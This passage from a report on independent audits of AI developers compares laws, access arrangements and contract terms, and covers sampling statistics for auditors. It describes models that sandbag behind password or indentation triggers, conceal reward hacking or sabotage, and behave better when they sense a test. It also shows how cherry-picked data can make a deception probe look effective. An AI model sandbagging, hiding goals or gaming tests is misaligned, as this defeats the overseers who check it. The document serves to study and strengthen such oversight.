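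The code also protects tests that evaluators design themselves. A signatory may not undermine an evaluation by storing or analysing the evaluators' prompts or the model's replies without their express permission. An evaluator could then use private prompts without revealing them to the developer's research staff. But this protection depends on the developer keeping its promise, whereas the Commission can order a developer to disable logging.

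A developer that has promised outside testing can skip it in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that meets certain conditions. The developer establishes this by comparing benchmark scores and looking for differences that could increase the risk, so the decision may rest largely on its own data. The second is when the developer searches early but fails to find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It then has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

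The developer chooses the evaluators, and the code does not let them sue for access. A developer that ignored the code would still have to satisfy the Commission that it complies with the AI Act, but the evaluators would lose the chance to test the model.

### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois's governor signed the state's audit law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

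Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks, which are published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The audit covers compliance and may not examine the model itself. If a developer's framework promises a test for deception, the developer could show that it ran the test even if the test data contained only instructed lies.

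The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. The law does not specify whether the auditor may query the model, record activations or run its own tests. An auditor could argue that it needs to do these things because the law also requires it to follow generally accepted auditing standards. A developer could reply that documents are enough to check compliance.

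A developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. It may do this to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. These are legitimate concerns, but the restrictions could prevent the auditor from depositing a copy of the data with an independent custodian.

The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must report its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, so it can use the report to disclose who selected each dataset. The developer then publishes a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report. According to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

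The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Failing to have the required audit is a violation, but the law sets no separate penalty for withholding a dataset from the auditor. The attorney general would probably have to argue that an audit without the data did not meet the law's requirements.

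California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act follow much the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither requires an independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's law, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use outside evaluators and how far those evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but developers can comply by reporting that none were. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state initially passed an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

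### Federal proposals and public pledges

No federal law requires audits of leading AI developers. DLA Piper cites the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress, as a sign that federal legislators are considering independent audits. A federal law could replace the Illinois audit in practice, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime that it has designated as substantially equivalent to its own, including on audits.

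The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a pledge, not a law, so an auditor cannot enforce it in court. The same is true of company leaders' public promises. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to continuously hosting outside evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman later made a similar commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

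Companies' policies leave them more room to refuse. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI when they are "available and feasible", but the developer decides whether those conditions apply. Public pledges can still influence a company, because breaking one may damage its reputation, but they do not determine which data an auditor will receive.

### New York City's hiring-tool law

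New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The law gives the auditor no separate right to obtain data from the employer or from the vendor that made the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. For tools that select candidates, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a low one, although publishing the ratio could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination.

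The city's rules normally require historical data, which means records from employers' actual use of the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data instead. The published summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and how it obtained or generated them. Historical data show what happened to real applicants, but they come from employers and vendors. If there are enough historical records, an auditor that suspects a problem cannot replace them with applications it wrote to expose the problem.

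The rules also let an auditor combine records from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on the combined result if it contributed its own records. For example, if the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at one employer, the impact ratio for women there is 0.50. If it selects 450 of 900 men and 440 of 900 women at the other employers, the combined selection rates are 50% for men and 46.5% for women, which gives a ratio of 0.93. The first employer can publish that figure even though, in its own hiring, the tool selects women at half the rate of men.

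For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers have considerable discretion over whether it covers their tools. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the usual rule of thumb in discrimination cases. This could mean that most tools are fair, or that employers with worse results stopped using the tool or decided the law did not apply to them.

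Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that auditors had trouble getting data. They concluded that the law had not established an effective system of audits.

Enforcement has also been weak. The New York state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so penalties can add up, but only if the city detects the violation.

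### Audits with a scope agreed by the company

Companies had commissioned audits of hiring tools before New York required them. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which researchers at Northeastern University examined pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with computer games. Pymetrics funded the work, gave the researchers access to its source code and data, and agreed on the questions with them in advance. Several of its employees co-authored the paper.

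The researchers found that the software correctly carried out the bias tests the company had promised. Their technical check was more thorough than Local Law 144 requires, since an auditor can calculate impact ratios without seeing any code. But the agreed scope did not include whether success in the games predicted success at work, and a tool that passes the bias tests could still reject good candidates for reasons unrelated to the job.

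HireVue, which sells video interviews and other assessments, commissioned an audit from ORCAA, a consultancy founded by Cathy O'Neil. In January 2021, HireVue publicised the result as evidence that its assessments were fair. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution argued in Fast Company that the audit report did not support such a broad claim. The audit covered only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers and did not examine the facial analysis that critics had attacked.

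Neither example shows that the auditors did poor work. An audit needs limits, and a company may have good reasons to start with one product. But a favourable finding within an agreed scope is weak evidence about anything outside it. A legal duty to be audited does not solve this problem if the law lets the company define the scope.

### A duty to be audited and a right to choose the data

The table compares the rules by who does the testing, whether they may run tests of their own and what refusal can cost.

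| Law or code | Applies in December 2026? | Who tests | Tests of their own | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | Yes | The Commission or its experts | Yes | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Annex VII | No; from December 2027 or August 2028 | A notified body | Yes, if the provider's tests are inadequate | No certificate, so no legal sale |
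| Digital Services Act | Yes | An auditor the platform hires | Yes, on the platform's systems | Up to 6% of turnover |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories | Evaluators the developer chooses | Yes | None under the code itself |
| Illinois SB 315 | No; audits from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | Not stated | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California and New York state laws | California only; New York from January 2027 | Nobody has to | No right to test | None, as there is no duty to be audited |
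| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes | An independent auditor | Test data only if historical data are insufficient | Up to $500, then $1,500 per violation |

Suppose a developer has 150 deceptive replies from its model and gives an auditor 100 of them. Under the Illinois law, the auditor would have a good case for demanding the other 50 if it knew they existed. It would have a weaker case for demanding that the developer run the model on 100 new prompts, because the law grants access to materials and does not mention tests. If the developer had never tested the model for concealment, the auditor could receive every file the company had and still learn nothing about concealment. Under Article 92, the Commission could write the missing prompts and run them itself.

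Most of the developer's reasons for limiting access apply to auditors taking data away, not to auditors choosing which data to examine. An auditor could draw a random sample on the developer's premises, run its own prompts on the developer's computers and leave with only the agreed results. Private prompts would need extra protection, since the developer could otherwise record them. A law could therefore give auditors the right to select records and supply prompts while keeping the security rules that Illinois allows. Until then, an auditor working for a developer has to negotiate those rights in the contract.

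## Choosing access that lets the auditor use its own data

Contracts and company announcements describe access to AI models in terms such as "grey-box", "secure" and "employee-like". An auditor can compare these arrangements by asking whether it can run its own inputs and see the activations they produce. With both, it can fit a probe on its own examples and check whether the developer's examples give the same result. An auditor that cannot see activations has to ask the developer for any information about the model's internals, and one that sees activations but cannot choose the inputs can study the internals only on the developer's examples.

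### Five kinds of access

| Arrangement | Own inputs? | Activations? | What the developer still controls | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query interface | Yes | No | Model version, standing instructions, filters and query limits | Stolen login keys |
| Interface that returns activations | Yes | Yes | The same, plus the layers and amount of data on offer | Activations may help someone reconstruct parts of the model |
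| Remote execution in a secure environment | Yes | The auditor's code can use them, but they may not leave | Which code runs and which results leave | Flaws in the environment or in the checks on results |
| On-site visit | Only if agreed | Only if agreed | Equipment, records and dates | Visitors may see or overhear secrets |
| Embedded evaluation | Usually, if comparable staff can | Only if comparable staff can | Permissions, and often when access ends | The same as for a visit, over a longer period |

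A query interface can offer more than the public version of a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several additions: the model's full written reasoning, versions saved during training, versions without safety training and a switch for the safety filters. None of these reveals the activations needed to calculate a probe's scores. If an auditor writes 200 examples of concealment because the developer's file has none, it can read the model's replies but must send the examples to the developer for scoring. The developer then sees the examples and returns scores that the auditor cannot check.

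An interface that returns activations solves this problem while the weights stay on the developer's servers. If each activation vector has 8,192 two-byte numbers, the example audit needs only about 6.6 megabytes, for one averaged vector from each of 400 replies. Saving a vector for every token of the same replies, at 300 tokens each and all 80 layers of a model, would produce about 157 gigabytes. The developer can therefore set a low limit on exports without stopping the audit. But the auditor should choose the layer, because the developer may already know which layer makes a probe look best. Steering experiments also require an interface that lets the auditor change activations while the model runs.

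With remote execution, the auditor sends its prompts and analysis code to a computer that can run the model, and only agreed results come back. The computer might use a secure enclave, a part of the hardware that even the machine's owner cannot easily inspect. This can hide the prompts from the developer and the weights from the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think such tools probably need to become faster on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves, for example, still required every party to be online at the same time.

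OpenMined, which develops privacy software, and the research group EleutherAI have demonstrated how outside evaluators can query a non-public training dataset. An auditor could use such queries to count the training examples that mention a particular deception benchmark, without copying the data. The developer still decides which dataset to connect, so the auditor also needs evidence that it is the one used in training.

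Working on site lets an auditor use sensitive systems without sending login details over the internet, and makes it easier to question staff. But it does not guarantee access to the model, as METR found at OpenAI.

In an embedded evaluation, outside auditors have access similar to that of employees, often for months. They can learn which datasets exist, who selected them and what alternatives were available. This matters because auditors cannot request data they don't know exists. They may also be able to test models earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

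A developer that won't allow any of this during training could start by running the auditor's tests itself on intermediate versions of the model, an option Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe in their report on embedded assessments. The auditor chooses the inputs, but the developer sees them and reports the results. The auditor can include some questions whose answers it knows, to make false reporting riskier.

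### The three access levels

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues group access into three levels, each including everything in the level below. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, with the additions described above | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, summary statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
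| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data, control over how the model picks words, probabilities of output words | Detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines | Full internal reports and transcripts, contents of training datasets, safety datasets | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large improvements in capability, and AL3 when a decision to release a much more capable model depends on the results. In their view, the levels correspond to three standards in the EU's code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. In January 2026, they considered AL2 clearly feasible for companies, but wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model.

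All three levels let the auditor write its own prompts, but only AL3 includes activations. The paper's overview counts viewing activations as grey-box access and describes AL2 as the grey-box level, but the detailed list for AL2 omits activations. An auditor with a contract for "grey-box access" or "AL2" might therefore be unable to fit a probe.

A developer can offer different levels of model access and information. An audit of a deception probe needs the activations available at AL3, but it may not need the safety datasets or the details of how the developer filters its training data. More information does not make up for less access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that a backdoor may be very hard to find through queries alone, even for an evaluator with the full training dataset.

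### The case for activations by default

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that evaluators need more than AL2. Because models may behave better when they recognise a test, even if they don't mention it, Apollo wants evaluators to assume that test awareness is always present and affects every black-box result.

In work with OpenAI on its model o3, researchers found that removing the model's reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. They had to edit the model's reasoning, which an ordinary query interface does not allow, but they did not need activations. A result from Anthropic more directly supports giving auditors access to activations. In its model Mythos Preview, tools that read activations found unspoken awareness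 of tests at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for spoken awareness. Anthropic took these measurements itself, so outsiders currently have to take them on trust.

Apollo Research makes three requests:

- Evaluators should get the model's full reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. They should get activations by default wherever they have reason to suspect test awareness or deliberate underperformance, even if the model seldom mentions tests.
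- If a developer steers its model to suppress test awareness, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
- Outside evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

Under the last request, the developer would have to justify refusing access, whereas now the evaluator usually has to justify asking for it. But equal access would give the evaluator nothing beyond what the developer's own staff have used.

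The steering request should also specify that the auditor can submit its own vectors. Otherwise, the developer could satisfy it with a switch that applies the developer's vector. The auditor could then repeat the developer's experiment but could not try other contrast pairs or controls. Controls matter because in the GLM-5 replication, an unrelated pair of sentences about a bookshelf had a surprisingly large effect.

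### Current terms for embedded evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the material would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders examine the material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

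METR has six people at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) describes the terms. The team has company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto publication. If Anthropic's risk staff can search transcripts or record activations on prompts they write, METR should be able to as well.

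OpenAI has published principles for outside assessments and agreed to a pilot with Apollo Research. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining models during training, testing and internal use. They will work under "scoped rules of access", so what they can examine depends on how OpenAI and Apollo define the scope. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so Apollo could at least tell readers if the scope excluded an important dataset.

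Apollo wants embedded evaluators to organise their work around the developer's safety claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove each claim. For evaluations of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that align and control it:

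1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
4. The developer would detect reasoning about subversion.

Starting from a claim helps an auditor decide which data to request before it sees what the developer has prepared. The third claim, for example, covers every internal transcript, so a single confirmed attempt would disprove it, whoever found the transcript, but confirming it is much harder. If an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no attempt, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, provided it would have recognised an attempt. Among 10 million transcripts, there could still be up to about 10,000 attempts. If the developer chose the 3,000 transcripts, the auditor cannot calculate even this limit.

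Two groups have proposed terms for the whole industry. One proposal is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published in September 2026 and signed by more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders. It calls for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data and tools as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. It also calls on developers not to retaliate against evaluators for choosing reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. The letter gives evaluators no explicit right to choose samples, and it does not require developers to explain refusals.

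The letter also makes an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. This could affect a probe's false-alarm rate, because the auditor needs ordinary conversations to set a threshold. If privacy rules prevent the auditor from reading them, the auditor could ask to run the probe where the conversations are stored and receive only the scores.

The Forum cites AEF-1, a standard that METR, SecureBio and the research group Transluce have begun to adopt, as an example of more detailed terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An auditor fitting a probe could argue that sufficient access must include activations. AEF-1 also recommends giving evaluators relevant information about training data, earlier internal results and known weaknesses.

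Charnock, Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, recommend that developers grant any additional request unless they have a specific reason to deny it, which they should share with the evaluator. Their examples of useful evidence include a random sample of the environments in which a developer trains its model. They favour continuous assessments, partly because a predictable schedule gives a developer time to select documents and prepare staff.

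| Terms or proposal | Access to data and tools | If the developer refuses or withholds something |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms for METR | Roughly equal to Anthropic's own risk teams | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified |
| OpenAI's pilot with Apollo | Within an agreed scope | Apollo can explain the limits publicly |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Equal to senior risk staff, except for sensitive customer and third-party data | No duty to explain; evaluators should disclose the access they had |
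| Apollo's white-box proposal | Equal to internal evaluators, with activations by default in some cases | The developer must show that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well |
| GovAI | Equal to risk staff or senior alignment researchers | The developer needs a specific reason and must share it with the evaluator |

### Developers' reasons for limits

Theft is the most serious concern, because someone who obtains a model's weights can run it without safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues cite research suggesting that access to activations and gradients could help someone recover some of a model's parameters. With remote access, an attacker might also steal the auditor's login details. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that stolen credentials are among the most common ways into an organisation's systems, and that leaked keys can remain valid for months. Developers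 can keep the weights on their own servers, limit exports, use keys that expire quickly and require the most sensitive work to be done on their premises. The auditor can still choose its own prompts under all of these limits.

Trade secrets are harder to protect because small details can be valuable. The length of an activation vector, for example, reveals one dimension of the model's design. If this matters to the developer, the auditor can fit its probe inside a secure environment and take away only the scores. On-site auditors may also overhear discussions or learn how engineers solve problems, then take that knowledge to a competitor. Developers can seat them away from unrelated work and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they examined. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue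 that an evaluator under such restrictions could in some respects pose less risk than an employee who can move directly to a competitor.

Random sampling can also protect a developer's secrets. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite an argument from Apollo that the training data an auditor would examine are sensitive mainly in bulk. A developer therefore reveals less by letting the auditor draw 200 items at random than by handing over the whole collection.

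Developers can set up secure facilities for customers' conversations, modelled on those where researchers analyse health records. Researchers work inside those facilities, and staff check anything the researchers want to take out. An auditor that has to read some conversations can do so in the developer's facility, after the developer has removed names. The developer should record how many conversations it removed or altered.

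Some test material is itself dangerous. Transcripts may contain details about pathogens or ways to defeat a model's safeguards, and a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safety training to plan a cyberattack. Developers can restrict such material to auditors with strong security and let them view it only under supervision. An audit of whether a model lies about its work would rarely need it. The audit contract can exclude named topics and leave the auditor free to write other prompts. If the developer approves every prompt, it will see the whole test in advance.

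Supporting an audit also takes staff time. Engineers must set up accounts, security staff must vet visitors, and lawyers must review documents. Much of this work resembles what a company does for any new employee, and standard contracts and a single point of contact would reduce it. Developers also worry that a court could force an auditor to hand over what it learned. The contract can require the auditor to tell the developer about any such demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court for confidential treatment.

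For security, a developer may want to log everything an outsider does, but the log would then contain test prompts that the auditor needs to keep private. One compromise is to let the developer record only the time, account and amount of data for each query, while an independent custodian holds the prompts in encrypted form. If the developer had evidence of theft or misuse, it could ask the custodian to decrypt them.

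### Access without independence

Critics object that access alone produces neither evidence nor independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

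Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms. Giving up the veto makes it harder for Anthropic to suppress a finding, but does not address friendships or a shortage of staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, disclosing conflicts and having non-embedded colleagues review the findings. Rotation may require more qualified people than the field has, and newcomers need time to learn a company's systems.

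Payment can create another conflict. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally charges its clients a market rate but does not accept fees that depend on the outcome. But like PharmaKinetics, an evaluator may still want to keep its customers.

Developers can also refuse access altogether. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

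EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The need for repeatable tests is another reason for auditors to use their own data. If an auditor bases its conclusions on files that never leave the developer's offices, nobody else can repeat the work without the developer's permission. An auditor that wrote its own prompts can give them to a second team, which can run them on the same model or, if the developer refuses, on models with public weights. The auditor can also keep its prompts if the developer ends the engagement.

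### Contract clauses on data

The clauses below would solve most of these problems. If the developer will accept only a few, the auditor should prioritize the first three over broader promises such as "full cooperation", because those three determine whether the auditor can work independently on the model's internals.

1. The auditor may run prompts of its own on the model, up to a stated number, without prior approval. The contract names any excluded topics.
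2. For those prompts, the auditor may record activations, or run its own code on them, at layers and token positions of its choice. If the audit includes steering, it may also submit its own steering vectors.
3. The developer identifies the exact model version, standing instructions and filters. It keeps that version available until the auditor has published its report and for a fixed period afterwards, so that another team can repeat the tests.
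4. For each dataset it supplies, the developer describes the population and states its size. The auditor draws the sample, on the developer's premises if necessary.
5. The auditor may request more data during the audit. The developer replies within five working days, and gives the specific reason for any refusal in writing. It also offers a substitute where it can, such as scores in place of conversations.
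6. The developer does not read, copy or train on the auditor's prompts and results, except in a security investigation under an agreed procedure.
7. The auditor may take away its own prompts, labels and probe scores. The developer has a fixed time to check other material for secrets and has to give a reason for each item it holds back.
8. The developer may suspend access because of a security incident, but not because of the auditor's methods or findings. If access ends early, the auditor keeps the results it has already taken away and may disclose the date and the stated reason.
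9. The auditor may publish the terms of its access, including who chose each dataset and which requests the developer refused.

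## Building the auditor's own test data

An auditor allowed to run its own prompts has to decide which situations matter, write or collect examples of them, and choose how to score the results before seeing any. If it then runs the developer's examples through the same test, the difference between the two results shows how much the finding depends on who chose the data.

### From a claim to a comparison

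Suppose a developer sells a coding assistant that reports on its own work. The developer says that a probe catches 90% of the assistant's deceptive replies with a 1% false-alarm rate, and supplies 100 deceptive replies as evidence. These figures are invented for this example. The auditor could test the developer's claim in six steps.

1. State the claim. The developer's sentence doesn't say which replies it covers, so the auditor rewrites it in a form that a test could disprove: "When the assistant tells a user something false about its work, although its own records show the truth, the probe flags at least 90% of those replies." The developer should confirm this wording. Otherwise it can answer any bad result by saying that it meant something else.

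2. Define the population. The auditor lists the situations in which the claim should hold, such as failed tests, skipped steps and deleted files, and decides how many examples of each to include. People who use the assistant at work can suggest situations that the auditor would not have thought of. The auditor finishes the list before opening the developer's file.

3. Write or draw the inputs. The most useful inputs create situations in which the auditor already knows the truth. For example, the auditor can give the assistant a program that cannot pass its test and ask for a progress report. If the assistant runs the test, sees it fail and reports that it passed, the auditor can label the reply without relying on the developer. Most replies may well be honest. If the assistant lies in 5% of runs, the auditor needs about 1,000 runs to collect 50 lies. Another company's AI model can help write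 variations.

4. Fix the labels, baseline and threshold. The written plan that fixes the baseline and threshold also states whether a careless mistake counts as a lie and how large a gap between the two datasets would matter. Two people label each reply without seeing its probe score.

5. Run both sets side by side, with the same model version, standing instructions, probe and threshold.

| Kind of lie | Caught in the developer's set | Caught in the auditor's set |
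|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 90 of 100 | 44 of 50 |
| False reports about failed tests | None supplied | 20 of 50 |

6. Investigate any gap. The probe catches 90% of the developer's examples and 64% of the auditor's. On instructed lies the two sets nearly agree, at 90% and 88%, so the gap comes almost entirely from a kind of lie that the developer's file leaves out.

If the probe had caught only 30 of the auditor's 50 instructed lies, the auditor would have more to explain. The developer might have picked test examples that suited the probe, or fitted the probe on those examples. The two sides might have labelled similar replies differently, or the auditor's examples might be faulty. To check the labels, annotators can relabel a mixture of both sets without knowing who supplied each example. To check for such fitting, the auditor can write close paraphrases of the developer's examples.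 If the probe catches the originals but misses the paraphrases, the developer probably fitted it to the originals.

Differences in software can also produce a gap. The non-profit ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra twice on its reasoning test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. If each organisation had used its own software and its own questions, nobody could have told whether the software or the questions caused the difference. When the developer and the auditor use different set-ups, the auditor should therefore run both datasets on both set-ups.

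### How many records to draw

Some claims are about whether a behaviour happens at all, such as a claim that an assistant never falsifies test results in ordinary use. To test one, the auditor can draw records at random and look for a counterexample. If the behaviour appears in a share p of the records, each random record has a probability of 1 − p of not showing it, and n independent records have a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of all missing it. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that probability can be no more than 0.05:

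(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Dividing by ln(1 − p) reverses the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative. For a behaviour present in 1% of records (p = 0.01), ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) is 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 records. When p is small, 3 ÷ p gives nearly the same answer.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises the behaviour whenever a record shows it. An auditor that recognises only half the cases has to replace p with p ÷ 2, which roughly doubles the sample.

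| Share of records with the behaviour | Records needed | Records needed if the auditor recognises half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

Recognising bad behaviour in test data can be harder than collecting it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated tool held about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to study the results, and he identified all five correctly. The tool's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tool had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and nearly always flagged it in individual transcripts, but those transcripts had little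 effect on averages taken over thousands. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores, as an auditor looking for rare behaviour should also do.

The records also have to be independent. If an auditor draws 299 messages from ten long conversations, it has looked at only ten situations. A sample large enough to contain one case is also far too small to measure a probe's catch rate. If 1% of records contain a case, the auditor would need about 5,000 records to collect 50 cases.

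Neither a sample of 299 nor one of 2,995 is reliable if someone removed the relevant records before the draw. Suppose a developer has a million transcripts, of which 10,000 show the behaviour, and deletes 9,900 of the 10,000 before the auditor arrives. The remaining 100 make up about 0.01% of the file. A random sample of 299 then has a 3% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 2,995 has a 26% chance. If the developer deletes all 10,000, the chance is zero for a sample of any size. A clean sample therefore supports a conclusion only about the file it was drawn from, and the auditor needs separate evidence that the file is complete.

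### Testing the method on models with known behaviours

An auditor also needs to know how often its method misses a behaviour or reports one that isn't there. It can find out with an auditing game. One team prepares several models, plants a hidden behaviour in some of them and keeps the answers secret. The other models should still have some harmless odd habits, because real models do. The auditor then examines every model with the access, time and thresholds planned for the real audit, and commits to an answer for each.

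In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its creators had trained it to reward hack, which means chasing high scores in training instead of doing what its developers want, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective.

People who know the answer cannot repeat the challenge, so Anthropic later gave it to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Success depended on interpretability tools and a tool for searching the model's training data. This is direct evidence that training data is valuable to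 an auditor, though it comes from one model with one planted objective. Anthropic also developed and tested the agents on the same challenge, which may have inflated their scores. An auditor can avoid this by developing its method on one group of models and testing it on another.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). A red team prepared five models and also chose the capability tests. Two of the models sandbagged. Cedar imitated a weaker model on most tests unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when its tool description had the usual four-space indentation. Two of the three harmless models had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

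The blue team, which played the auditor, had the models' weights and 160 hours to work. To win, it had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each harmless model no more than 50%, with understandable evidence for every accusation. It classified one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have classified two or three correctly on average. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

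The comparison data caused one of these errors. The blue team judged its deception probe's scores against a small set of harmless conversations, which made Maple, a harmless model, seem suspicious. The effect disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. The probe was right about Cedar, but the team didn't trust it enough to rely on it. The team did avoid one mistake by instructing each model to underperform and checking whether the probe's score rose. Oak's score did not rise, so the team disregarded that probe.

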